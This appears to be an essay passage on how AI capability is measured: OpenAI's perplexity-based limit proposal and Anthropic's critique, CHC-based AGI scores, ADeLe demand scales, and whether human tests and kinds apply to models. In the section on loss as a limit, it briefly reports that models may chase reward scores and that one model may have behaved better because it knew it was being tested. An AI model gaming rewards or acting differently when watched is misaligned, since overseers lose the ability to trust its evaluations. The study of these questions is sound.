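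Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity "does not directly correspond to a task we care about" and that it wasn't clear in advance which abilities would appear at which level. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, where the average uncertainty would be close to that of a coin toss, but doesn't know what they will be. Someone who learned in 2022 that a future model would reach 0.76 could not have worked out that it would solve open problems in mathematics. For now, loss is therefore more useful for warning that new abilities may appear than for predicting what they will be.

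### Which text should a model predict?

The formula for loss doesn't specify which text a model should predict. Pachocki's figures come from OpenAI's own codebase because the company relies most on these numbers to track its progress. That practical reason doesn't depend on an idea of intelligence. But Pachocki also says that predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data.

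The choice of text can change which model scores better. Suppose model A has a loss of 0.70 on code and 2.00 on novels, while model B has 0.80 on code and 1.80 on novels. A is better on code alone, but if half the tokens come from each source, A's loss is 1.35 and B's is 1.30. A leads only when code makes up more than two thirds of the tokens. An index that combines coding and social tasks has the same weighting problem, but here the weights are harder to see because they are set by the mix of text.

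Using "all human text" wouldn't settle how much each kind of text should count. People have written far more advertisements than mathematical proofs, and someone who wants proofs to count for more has to say why. The reason for favoring one kind of text can be practical. A biologist, for example, might say that a model's ability to predict research papers matters for their work. But someone who says that proofs are more intellectual than advertisements is relying on the ordinary concept of intelligence.

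Even within a single document, the average weights every token equally. In a proof of 1,000 tokens, one token might contain the key idea. If a model raises its probability for that token from 1% to 90%, its loss on the proof falls by only about 0.0045. If it raises its probability for every token from 60% to 61%, the loss falls by about 0.0165, nearly four times as much. A mathematician would probably value the first improvement more, but the loss alone would not be enough to tell which one occurred.

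A model can also predict text well when the text is false. If programmers often describe a function wrongly in their comments, a model will predict those comments better by giving the mistake a high probability. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers say a low perplexity score doesn't prove accuracy.

### Comparing developers

Pachocki's proposal needs a number that different companies can share, but companies use different test texts, train on different data, and split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, each with a total loss of 3. If one splits the text into four tokens and the other into three, their losses per token will be 0.75 and 1.00.

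Dividing the total by the number of bytes instead of the number of tokens solves this part of the problem, because both models then get the same result, about 0.36 bits per byte. The newsletter thezvi quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, suggesting this measure for future comparisons. Suleyman also reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base. That figure is directly comparable with OpenAI's because OpenAI let Microsoft use its test text and both companies split text the same way.

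Another difficulty is that once the text is shared, a developer could train on it or on very similar material. A secret text held by an independent body might help, but someone would still have to choose its contents, and a text that resembled one company's training data would favour that company.

The comparison within OpenAI may also be imperfect. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split text differently from GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for the change. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the graph's shape might be an artefact of the measurement. Like the early thermometer makers, developers would have to agree on procedures before trusting small differences between readings.

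### Better models with the same loss

In a December reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he argues that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, the first being that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

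To make this argument, Kaplan set OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives these figures:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

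GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the capability index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of this gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, so a rule barring models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's test text, but their index scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. That loss can't be compared with OpenAI's figures because the two companies used different texts.

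Pachocki had already listed this weakness, noting that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without reducing its perplexity. Loss measures how well a model predicts each token immediately. Many people who couldn't multiply 4,817 by 2,936 instantly could do it with a pencil. Similarly, o3 can write out a long chain of working before it answers, and a test of immediate prediction doesn't measure how much that helps.

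*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. A low loss is good evidence that a model can do at least certain things, but a high loss is weak evidence that it can't do more, because later training may add a great deal. This matters for safety, where people usually want to know the most a model could do.

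One could defend Pachocki by saying that reinforcement learning only brings out abilities that pretraining has already produced. Pachocki describes later training as "targeted elicitation" of a model's latent capabilities. On this view, GPT-4.5 may have had more latent ability than o3, but OpenAI did less to bring it out. However, bringing out an ability is as hard to distinguish from teaching one here as it was for Harding and Sharadin's retrained models, so "latent ability" can describe almost anything a model later learns. The claim would be easier to test if OpenAI gave GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o the same reinforcement learning and compared the results.

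The ordinary concept of intelligence includes both potential and success in solving problems. Someone who thinks of intelligence as potential may choose GPT-4.5 as the more intelligent model, while someone who thinks of it as success in solving problems will choose o3. Asking which model is really more intelligent therefore won't resolve the disagreement. A company choosing a model for a job can ignore the question, because it needs to know what the finished model can do.

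### Does a lower loss cause new abilities?

Pachocki's most striking evidence is that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics after the company moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76. thezvi accepts this account but doubts it shows that the lower loss was the cause, because nearly everything about AI models improves over time. The lower-loss model probably also had better reinforcement learning and better tools. The same doubt applies to the general factor in benchmark scores.

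The history of OpenAI's models gives some support to this doubt. According to thezvi, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in loss, though they were released almost three years apart. In that time, developers learned to train models to reason at length, and the models became much more capable. If loss were the main cause of progress, we would expect much less improvement over those years.

In 2026 the pattern reversed. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the losses of 13 OpenAI models for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They estimate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and about seven times as fast afterwards, by 0.156 a year. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only in small part to automation. But the ECI didn't speed up as much, according to 机器之心's report on METR's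 analysis.

The ECI's scale is partly arbitrary, but that can't easily explain why the ECI didn't speed up if loss suddenly began to fall faster. Suppose capability depended only on loss and changed smoothly as loss fell. Models from just before and just after February 2026 would have had nearly the same loss, so a small fall in loss would have added the same number of ECI points before and after that date. If loss began to fall seven times as fast, the ECI should have begun to rise seven times as fast, however its scale was stretched. It didn't, so either something besides loss affects the ECI or the data are too noisy to show the change. Thirteen models, only some of them from 2026, are too few to rule out noise.

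Loss may still contribute a great deal to capability over a large range. In Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra has by far the lowest loss and by far the highest capability score. But loss may be a poor way to rank models that are close together or that had different training afterwards.

### Loss as a limit

Companies usually try to make a model's test results look better than they should, but a limit on loss would give them a reason to make the loss look worse. 机器之心 summarises Kaplan's examples of how a developer could do this: changing how training slows down at the end, adding a second training objective, or using a method that doesn't predict tokens one after another. Each could raise the measured loss without harming the model that customers use. Since customers don't pay for a low loss, the developer would lose almost nothing. Making a model look weak on the ECI is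 harder, because the developer would have to weaken the product or falsify the results.

Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with much more reinforcement learning. A badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what people want. Anthropic put four Claude models through a similar process after pretraining, then ran automated audits for misaligned behaviour. Lower scores are better, and they fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan considers this preliminary evidence, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason.

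These objections apply less to Pachocki's proposal than to a limit on loss alone, because the proposal refers to "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add the ECI or a similar index, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. So the practical disagreement is mostly about how much weight to put on loss. Giving more weight to the ECI would cover reinforcement learning, but it would also require choosing benchmarks, whereas measuring loss requires choosing text.

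### Why the number matters

Pachocki's fourth weakness is that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, so we can't tell from the loss alone how close a model is to the best possible prediction. Some of what programmers write is unpredictable, such as an arbitrary name for a file, so no model will reach a loss of 0. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's text were 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the avoidable loss (0.06 of 0.16). If it were 0.30, the same fall would remove only 13%.

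Pachocki expects that near the floor, smaller reductions in perplexity will correspond to "larger leaps in model intelligence". This could be true only if intelligence is something other than perplexity. If intelligence were defined as low perplexity, just as Boring defined it as what the tests test, a smaller reduction would be a smaller leap by definition. The examples in the proposal suggest that Pachocki instead judges intelligence by coherent paragraphs, fluent conversation, reasoning and original mathematics.

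Many people would take these as signs of intelligence in a person. Someone who calls loss a benchmark for general intelligence because it tracks these signs is relying on the ordinary concept, even though no step of the calculation uses it. One could replace that standard with a list of measurable results, such as the number of open problems solved, but then someone has to explain why the list includes mathematics and not, say, comforting a grieving friend.

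The case for using loss to limit development can be made without the word "intelligence". Pachocki reports that transformative abilities in cybersecurity emerged as losses fell below 0.8, and argues that models with a still lower loss may have abilities that nobody has thought to test. A developer could accept a limit for that reason if the evidence connecting loss with dangerous abilities were strong enough. The best text for measuring loss would then be the text on which loss most reliably predicted those abilities.

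## Should theories of human mental abilities be used to describe AI models?

The ECI and prediction loss each give a model a single number, which doesn't show what the model is good or bad at. Psychologists have a detailed theory of how human mental abilities relate to one another, and some AI researchers use it to profile a model's strengths and weaknesses. They borrow the theory's list of abilities as well as the word "intelligence", and the list includes names, such as "working memory", that readers associate with people.

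### How psychologists divide up the mind

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory combines Raymond Cattell and John Horn's distinction between fluid and crystallised intelligence with John Carroll's hierarchy of three levels. The top level is the general factor, g. The middle level contains broad abilities such as fluid reasoning, short-term memory and visual processing, and the bottom level contains narrow abilities such as finding the rule behind a set of examples. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a version by the psychologist Kevin McGrew with 16 broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones.

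Psychologists built the theory by applying factor analysis to a century of test results, so it describes how people differ. This method cannot detect an ability that all adults share equally. For example, nearly all adults know that a cup still exists when someone puts a box over it, so their scores on a test of this would vary too little to correlate with their scores on other tests. The theory may therefore omit abilities that people share but an AI model lacks.

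### A definition of artificial general intelligence

People use the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for AI that is roughly as capable as a person in all areas, but they disagree about what would qualify. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define it as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They derive ten abilities from CHC theory, each worth up to 10 points of a total score of 100.

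| Ability | Examples of what it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a document, finding typing errors | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, planning, working out what others know | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reversing a list of numbers, following a long film | 2 | 4 |
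| Long-term memory storage | Recalling what a user said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Describing and generating images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, reacting and moving a mouse quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

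GPT-4 came out in 2023 and GPT-5 in 2025. OpenAI has since released several stronger models, so the totals for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are a poor guide to how close current AI is to a score of 100.

Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks instead of supplying a fixed dataset, and anyone can grade a model by hand. In one reasoning question, Mary carries a can containing mouldy crisps to the cashier, and the model has to say whether she is likely to know about the mould. Without a fixed dataset, it is harder for a developer to train a model on the exact test, but two careful graders may give the same model different scores.

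CHC theory settles some of the choices behind the score, including which abilities to list. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) considers this a strength because the people proposing the definition can't revise the list to suit the result they want. But they still had to decide how to adapt human tests to machines and how to weight and combine the abilities. The paper also criticizes the definition for not specifying whether a model may rely on prompting to succeed.

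When abilities are weighted equally, each one's weight depends on how many are listed. McGrew's list treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two, which gives long-term memory 20 points. Merging them and weighting the resulting nine abilities equally raises GPT-5's score from 57 to 61 and GPT-4's from 27 to 28. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also starts from CHC theory but uses only five domains and gives half the total weight to sensorimotor ability, so a chatbot that was perfect in the other four but couldn't move or touch anything would score 50%.

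Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory abilities on McGrew's list because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors or limbs. CHC theory can't justify leaving them out, since it also treats smell, touch and movement as broad abilities. A designer could justify the omission by saying that the test is meant for software, but the stated reason depends on a view about what belongs to the mind, which people who disagree about intelligence often disagree about too.

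This definition gives little weight to social ability. Working out what other people know is worth 2 points, and a few related skills come under common sense and image captioning. The Americans Sternberg questioned made social competence one of the three main parts of intelligence, so the definition is closer to psychologists' tests than to the everyday concept.

Adding up the points also lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues compare an artificial mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts. If we took this comparison literally and scored each model by its lowest ability, both models would get 0. The researchers acknowledge that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

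They also accept that other weights could be reasonable. But they say their score doesn't directly predict automation, so they can't justify equal weights by how often people use each ability at work. They can only justify them by convention, or by a view of what general human cognition consists of.

A model that scores zero for memory storage can still reread a long record of earlier conversations, and one that misremembers facts can search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn against mistaking them for the missing ability, partly because rereading everything takes a lot of computation and fails on projects that last for weeks. But suppose a later product kept reliable notes for years without needing much computation. A customer would have no reason to care whether the information was inside the model or in a file, and a grader who still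 gave the product a zero would be requiring it to remember somewhat as people do.

### Rating the tasks first

*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks before it describes models. Its method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), rates each question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover general capabilities such as logical reasoning and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two rate how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. For example, ten easy additions in one question require no more quantitative reasoning than a single addition, but they give a model more chances to make a mistake.

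In a 2025 preprint of this work, Zhou and colleagues trace words such as "smart" to folk psychology and note that psychologists used everyday words to identify mental traits. They think that "reasoning" and "comprehension" are meaningful when applied to machines, but that "working memory" and "processing speed" are not very informative about AI. The latter two together make up a fifth of the AGI score. ADeLe's scales draw on research on people, animals and AI.

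For example, in a well-known story, Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The question of where Sally will look for it might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in this way. Five people rated a sample, and their agreement averaged 0.83 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86.

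Microsoft's *ADeLe* defines a model's ability on each scale as the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success. Unlike difficulty in the ECI, the demand levels don't depend on which other models took the test. They can also explain results that seem to conflict. One DeepSeek model has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical GSM8K question demands only level 2 in quantitative reasoning and level 1 in logical reasoning, and the model got 90.5% of that benchmark right. On OlymMATH Hard, where the demands are around 4 or 5, it got 13.3%. Either score alone might have misled someone about whether the model can reason.

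Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to predict whether 15 models would answer particular questions correctly. Microsoft reports an accuracy of about 88% for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This figure is hard to interpret alone, because if a model gets 80% of the questions right, someone who always predicts success will be right 80% of the time. Stronger evidence for the ratings is that predictions based on them were better than those of methods that learn directly from the text of the questions, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. Predictions based on two alternative sets of categories were also much worse.

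These predictions are a reason to use a scale, regardless of where its name came from. Once GPT-4o has rated the questions, we could rename "metacognition" as "scale 7" and the predictions would be just as accurate. The ratings depend more on ordinary meanings, because a rater has to rely on the usual sense of a word where the written instructions leave room for judgement. Accurate predictions also don't show that a model monitors its own thinking as a person does.

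### Profiles for the workplace

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) adapt this method for employers deciding which work to give to AI. They chose 18 capabilities that an employer can usually take for granted in an adult but not in a machine, including planning, remembering events and knowing that hidden objects still exist.

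GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rated how much each of 19,535 benchmark questions required each of 18 capabilities. Their ratings hardly agreed for two capabilities, attention and remembering to do something later, so the researchers dropped both. They merged the other 16 into eight groups because the questions tended to require certain capabilities together. The groups therefore depend partly on the choice of benchmarks, and work may require separately some capabilities that these questions require together.

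A statistical model then estimates each AI system's capabilities from its right and wrong answers. For each capability a question requires, the statistical model subtracts the question's demand from the system's level. Suppose, ignoring a constant in the formula, that a system exceeds the demand on language by 2 and falls short on planning by 2.

| How the two capabilities combine | Combined margin | Chance of success |
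|---|---|---|
| Strength fully makes up for weakness | 0 | 50% |
| Rule that Prunty and colleagues use | −1.3 | 21% |
| The weakest capability decides | −2 | 12% |

Prunty and colleagues chose the middle rule because it worked well on 20 simulated systems to which they had assigned capabilities. This shows that the calculation can recover a profile if tasks combine capabilities in this way but, as they acknowledge, not that real tasks do.

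The study profiled Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-nano and o4-mini. The OpenAI models are all small, so the results don't compare the two companies' best models. All six had similarly shaped profiles. They were strongest in factual knowledge, language and social cognition, and weakest in planning actions, reasoning about how to use things, and object permanence, the knowledge that hidden objects still exist. A test designed only to measure differences between adults could easily have missed the weakness in object permanence. But the evidence for that weakness is limited, because the questions were mostly text and the study's model separated object permanence from other capabilities especially poorly.

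To find out what work requires, the researchers surveyed employees in six fields and kept 410 responses. Each employee chose their five most important activities, then imagined building a "robot helper" for each one and divided 100 points among the five capabilities it would need most. Planning, factual knowledge, procedural knowledge, working memory and language were important in nearly every activity. When the researchers combined these points with the systems' profiles, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked as the most suitable system for all 18 activities. The order of the other systems changed most for social activities, and GPT-4o-mini rose to third for building rapport.

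These suitability scores can help an employer decide what to try first, but they aren't probabilities of success. The employees rated how important a capability was, not how much of it a task needed, and a job can depend mainly on language while requiring only simple language. They also rarely chose object permanence, perhaps because people don't notice themselves using it.

A deeper problem is that employees described what their work demands of a person. Human programmers rely heavily on planning and on memory for procedures, but an AI model may reach the same result in another way. Prunty and colleagues say that only evidence from AI systems in use can show where the human description misleads. The names of the abilities can also mislead. A manager may take the high scores for social cognition to mean that the system will be tactful with an angry customer, but those scores came largely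 from written questions about what characters know or feel.

### Does a test measure the same thing in a model?

In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) compare giving a language model a human psychological test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot had died. Psychologists choose and score test questions using results from a particular population of people, and Sühr and colleagues argue that the scores may mean something different outside that population.

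One reason is contamination, which means that a model's training data may have included the test questions or close copies of them. Evaluators can partly deal with this by writing new questions or, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, rewording old ones.

Even with new questions, a test may depend on different things in people and in models. Wicherts and colleagues found that intelligence tests lacked measurement invariance between generations. Comparing people with models also requires measurement invariance, which means that a person and a model with the same level of a trait are equally likely to give each answer. Without it, we can't compare their scores as measures of that trait.

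Sühr and colleagues illustrate this with an item from a personality questionnaire, which asks people how far they agree that they are "inventive" and find "clever ways to do things". Psychologists treat the answer as evidence of open-mindedness. In a simple model:

answer = α + λ × open-mindedness + other influences

Here α is the average answer at an average level of open-mindedness, and λ is the loading, or how strongly the answer depends on the trait. Measurement invariance requires α, λ and the spread of the other influences to be the same for people and models. λ was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 when Sühr and colleagues gave the questionnaire to GPT-4 100 times. Squaring λ gives the share of the variation in answers that open-mindedness accounts for, which is 36% in people and about 6% in GPT-4.

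This is good evidence against reading GPT-4's answer as a sign of how open-minded it is. But 100 runs of one model differ mostly because of random choices between tokens, whereas 470 people have different personalities. GPT-4's answers didn't vary on 18 of the 60 items. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a questionnaire could distinguish between models, and no direct evidence about tests of ability, which would need their own checks.

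A test of a human mental ability may not measure the same ability in an AI model. Repeating nine digits backwards is a reasonable test of a person's working memory because the person has to hold the digits in mind. A language model still has the digits in its input while it answers, so its score may depend on how well it copies and reorders text, even if the questions are new.

A model can also have average scores similar to people's on a personality questionnaire without having any personality. On a scale from 1 to 5, people's averages tend to fall near the middle. Many questionnaires reverse the scoring of some items, so a model that always chooses "agree a little" gets 4 on ordinary items and 2 on reversed ones. If there are equal numbers of each, it averages 3.

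### What a chatbot's IQ score means

These problems matter when someone quotes an IQ score for a chatbot. A typical IQ scale compares a person with others of the same age:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose people average 30 correct answers with a standard deviation of 6, and a chatbot gets 42. The formula gives the chatbot an IQ of 130, higher than about 98% of people. But someone has to choose which age group to compare it with, and a chatbot has no age comparable to a person's. Even then, the score only means that the chatbot answered as many questions correctly as a person with an IQ of 130 would.

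People who quote a chatbot's high IQ score usually mean that the chatbot is cleverer than nearly everyone. For a person, a high score supports some wider conclusions, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and IQ predicts results at school. Researchers established these relationships in people and would have to establish them again for AI models, because a model's abilities can be combined very differently. GPT-5, for example, got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, a profile few people come close to. A score based on human averages is therefore a poor guide to what else such a system can do.

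People can make the same mistake with professional exams. A model that passes the bar exam may still invent court cases, which a lawyer who has passed it is unlikely to do. Sühr and colleagues mention that a Wyoming judge sanctioned three lawyers for citing fake cases produced by AI. The case shows what can happen when someone assumes that a model with legal knowledge is also careful with sources, though it doesn't show that exam scores had misled these lawyers.

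Researchers can still reasonably report that a model solved 42 of 60 new puzzles and that people averaged 30, since those scores describe only performance on the puzzles.

### Starting from human theory on purpose

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to look for traits that distinguish AI models from one another, some of which may have no human equivalent. Freiesleben (2026) instead recommends starting from human theory in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. People who hear that a model "reasons" will understand the word as they would for a person. If researchers begin with a well-supported theory of human reasoning, their technical definition will stay closer to what readers understand by the word.

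On this approach, a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, the set of relations we expect it to have with other constructs and with observations. CHC theory links reasoning to tasks such as continuing a number sequence, and predicts that people who reason well tend to have good working memory. Researchers would write tests for each task, combine the results into a reasoning score, and check whether many models' scores show the expected relations. Freiesleben prefers this to rival accounts of validity partly because it doesn't require proof that a model contains a real thing called reasoning.

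If reasoning and working memory turn out to be unrelated in models, either the tests are bad or the theory doesn't fit models. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, because AI benchmarks are less mature than psychological ones, but would allow researchers to revise the theory for models. A single model with strong reasoning and weak working memory wouldn't refute CHC theory, because the theory describes tendencies across a population, and some people have uneven profiles too.

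Freiesleben's proposal deliberately takes its meanings from human psychology to avoid misleading people. That is a good reason when an evaluator plans to use the word "reasoning" in public. It is a much weaker reason for an engineer who needs to know which model will fill in tax forms correctly and could test that directly.

Two difficulties remain even for public claims. First, CHC theory comes from psychologists and only partly matches everyday usage, as its treatment of social ability suggests. Second, Freiesleben accepts that revising the network changes the meaning of the construct. If researchers gradually remove the links between reasoning and everything people expect to go with it, readers will be misled again unless someone tells them about the change or replaces the word.

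Freiesleben's disagreement with Sühr and colleagues is smaller than it first appears. Freiesleben agrees that contamination can invalidate human tests and doesn't propose simply giving them to models. Sühr and colleagues say that anyone who claims to measure a trait with a clear human equivalent, such as intelligence, must show that it has the relations we expect from research on people. Both would reject a "reasoning" score that shared only its name with human reasoning. They differ mainly on whether researchers should begin with human constructs or adopt them only after finding evidence that they fit AI models.

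### Intelligence or achievement

In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) use "intelligence" for both people and machines but define it separately for each. They define human intelligence as a person's maximal capacity to achieve a new goal using perception and thought, and artificial intelligence as a system's maximal capacity to do so using computational algorithms. They would measure both with unfamiliar tasks, the same procedure for every test-taker, and answers that experts agree are right or wrong.

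These matching definitions let researchers compare people and machines without assuming that they think alike. Unlike Freiesleben's network, they don't require a model's abilities to form the same pattern as a person's. But they support fewer predictions. Someone who learns that a system is intelligent in this sense knows that it can solve some new problems, but not whether it has a good memory.

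Gignac and Szodorai treat novelty as the most important condition for intelligence, which requires success on problems a person hasn't met before. Success on practised problems shows achievement or expertise. On this view, a chatbot's IQ score may measure achievement if the chatbot trained on similar tests. In 2024 they concluded that the evidence for artificial achievement and expertise was much stronger than the evidence for artificial intelligence.

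A practical evaluator also has reason to prefer new problems to ones that a model may have memorised, but it's hard to decide what counts as new. Gignac and Szodorai say that, ideally, a person taking a test shouldn't even know what type of question to expect. Few written tests could meet this standard for a model trained on a large part of the internet. Yet Gignac and Szodorai illustrate objective scoring in an intelligence test with a question about the meaning of "ambiguous", which a person can hardly answer without having met the word. If a person's earlier reading doesn't make that question a test of achievement rather than intelligence, they need to explain why a model's training does.

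Some newer results meet even a strict standard of novelty. When a model solves an open mathematics problem, as Pachocki reports OpenAI's models have done, it can't have learned the solution from its training data because nobody had found one. Someone who accepts Gignac and Szodorai's 2024 definition should count this as evidence of artificial intelligence, at least in mathematics. Anyone who still disagrees because real intelligence must include common sense or tact is using a different concept.

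## Is AI capability a natural kind, a social kind or neither?

Psychologists group a set of tasks as "working memory" partly because people who do well on some of them tend to do well on the rest. A benchmark designer who groups twenty tests as "reasoning" may have no comparable evidence about AI models. The grouping might match a real division in how models work, or it might just be convenient. Philosophers discuss this difference in terms of natural and social kinds. If certain tasks belong together because of how models work, researchers can find out which tasks to include in a test instead of relying on an idea of what takes intelligence.

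### Gold, dirt and tigers

A natural kind is a grouping that supports prediction and explanation because its members share underlying causes. Khalidi (2015) contrasts gold with dirt in *Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks*. Someone who knows that a substance is gold can infer its melting point (1,337 kelvin), density and electrical conductivity. Knowing that a substance is dirt supports almost no inferences, because sand, oil and soot have little in common except being unwanted where they are.

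On Khalidi's account, a natural kind has core properties that cause its other properties. The core properties of gold are the numbers of protons and neutrons in its atoms, which cause its density, colour and melting point. Correlation alone isn't enough. A jeweller might reliably infer a metal's melting point from its exact colour, shine and softness without knowing why these properties go together.

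Living things are less uniform than gold. A tiger with three legs and no stripes is still a tiger. The philosopher Richard Boyd therefore proposed that a natural kind can be a cluster of properties that some mechanism tends to keep together. In a species, the mechanisms include reproduction and shared ancestry. No single property is essential, and the boundaries can be fuzzy. Khalidi requires causal links between the properties but not always a mechanism that maintains the cluster. Magnus (2014), in *NK≠HPC*, argues that Boyd's clusters are only one form of natural kind.

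AI models could form natural kinds even though people build them. Khalidi (2015), in *Three Kinds of Social Kinds*, points out that polyethylene and dogs are also largely human creations. Polyethylene's strength still doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it.

### Recessions, residents and looping effects

A social kind exists, or has the boundaries it has, because of human practices and purposes. Khalidi shows that social kinds depend on people in different ways. An economy can be in recession even if nobody has the concept of a recession. Money can't exist unless people have the concept of money, although a banknote that falls from the printing press into a crack in the floor is still money. Permanent residency depends on people even more, because officials have to create the category and then decide that a particular person belongs to it.

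Khalidi thinks recessions and money could be natural kinds as well as social ones, because their properties are causally linked. In a recession, for example, falling demand and unemployment affect each other. Permanent residents are different, because their shared properties come from a rule. If legislators required every permanent resident to be able to swim 100 metres underwater, all of them could do it, but sociologists would have no reason to research the connection, because the rule would already explain it.

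Suppose a company defines an "expert-level" model as one that scores 90% on five tests. All its expert-level models will score 90% on those tests by definition, but the company would have discovered something if they also did well on a sixth test that played no part in the definition.

Social kinds can also change because people respond to being classified. The philosopher Ian Hacking (2006), in *Kinds of People*, calls this the looping effect and illustrates it with multiple personality. Around 1970 a few psychiatrists began to diagnose the condition, and more and more unhappy people showed its symptoms. At first a patient had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was 17. Therapists came to expect more personalities and encouraged patients to reveal them. Television talk shows spread the idea that childhood abuse was the cause, and patients then recovered memories of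 abuse. A description of these patients that was accurate in 1975 could therefore be wrong by 1985.

Hacking analyses such cases using five elements: the classification, the people in it, institutions such as clinics, beliefs about the condition, and the experts who produce those beliefs. He had earlier defended a contrast between natural and human kinds. In *On Boyd*, he welcomed Boyd's clusters but resisted applying the idea of natural kinds to people. By 2006 he thought neither category was useful. One can accept his account of looping without sharing this view, since the account describes how a grouping changes, whatever type of kind it is.

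### Is human intelligence a kind?

Serpico (2018), in *What Kind of Kind Is Intelligence?*, asks whether human intelligence is a natural kind. Psychologists and geneticists usually treat it as a quantity, like height. Everyone has some height, so height doesn't sort people into kinds, and neither does intelligence when treated this way.

Serpico therefore tries to describe intelligence as one of Boyd's clusters. Its properties would include scores on IQ subtests and the mental processes behind them, and the general factor g would be the mechanism that holds the cluster together. This allows two people to be equally intelligent in different ways, just as two tigers can differ and still be tigers.

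People can get the same score for unrelated reasons. One person may have a low IQ because of phenylketonuria, an inherited condition that can disrupt brain development if it isn't treated with a special diet. Another may have a low IQ because of a head injury or very little schooling. The two may also have failed different parts of the test. The cluster is a natural kind only if g is a real cause, and correlations between test scores can't establish that it is.

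Serpico concludes that we needn't treat intelligence as a kind and would learn more by studying specific mental processes. He compares searching for genes for intelligence to searching for genes for how fast an animal escapes predators. Biologists can measure that speed and rank animals by it, but they would do better to look for genes affecting the traits that make an animal fast. So intelligence might be measurable even if it isn't a kind.

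### Three candidates in AI

AI researchers use "capability" for narrow skills such as adding two-digit integers, for broad abilities such as reasoning, and for the general capability that an index is meant to measure.

Models that can add may do it in different ways, such as from memory or digit by digit. Knowing that a model can add lets us predict its answer to 23 + 34 and not much else, so models that can add are a poor candidate for a natural kind. We can still treat the ability as a single property, like a person's height, and measure it without claiming that it has the same causes in every model.

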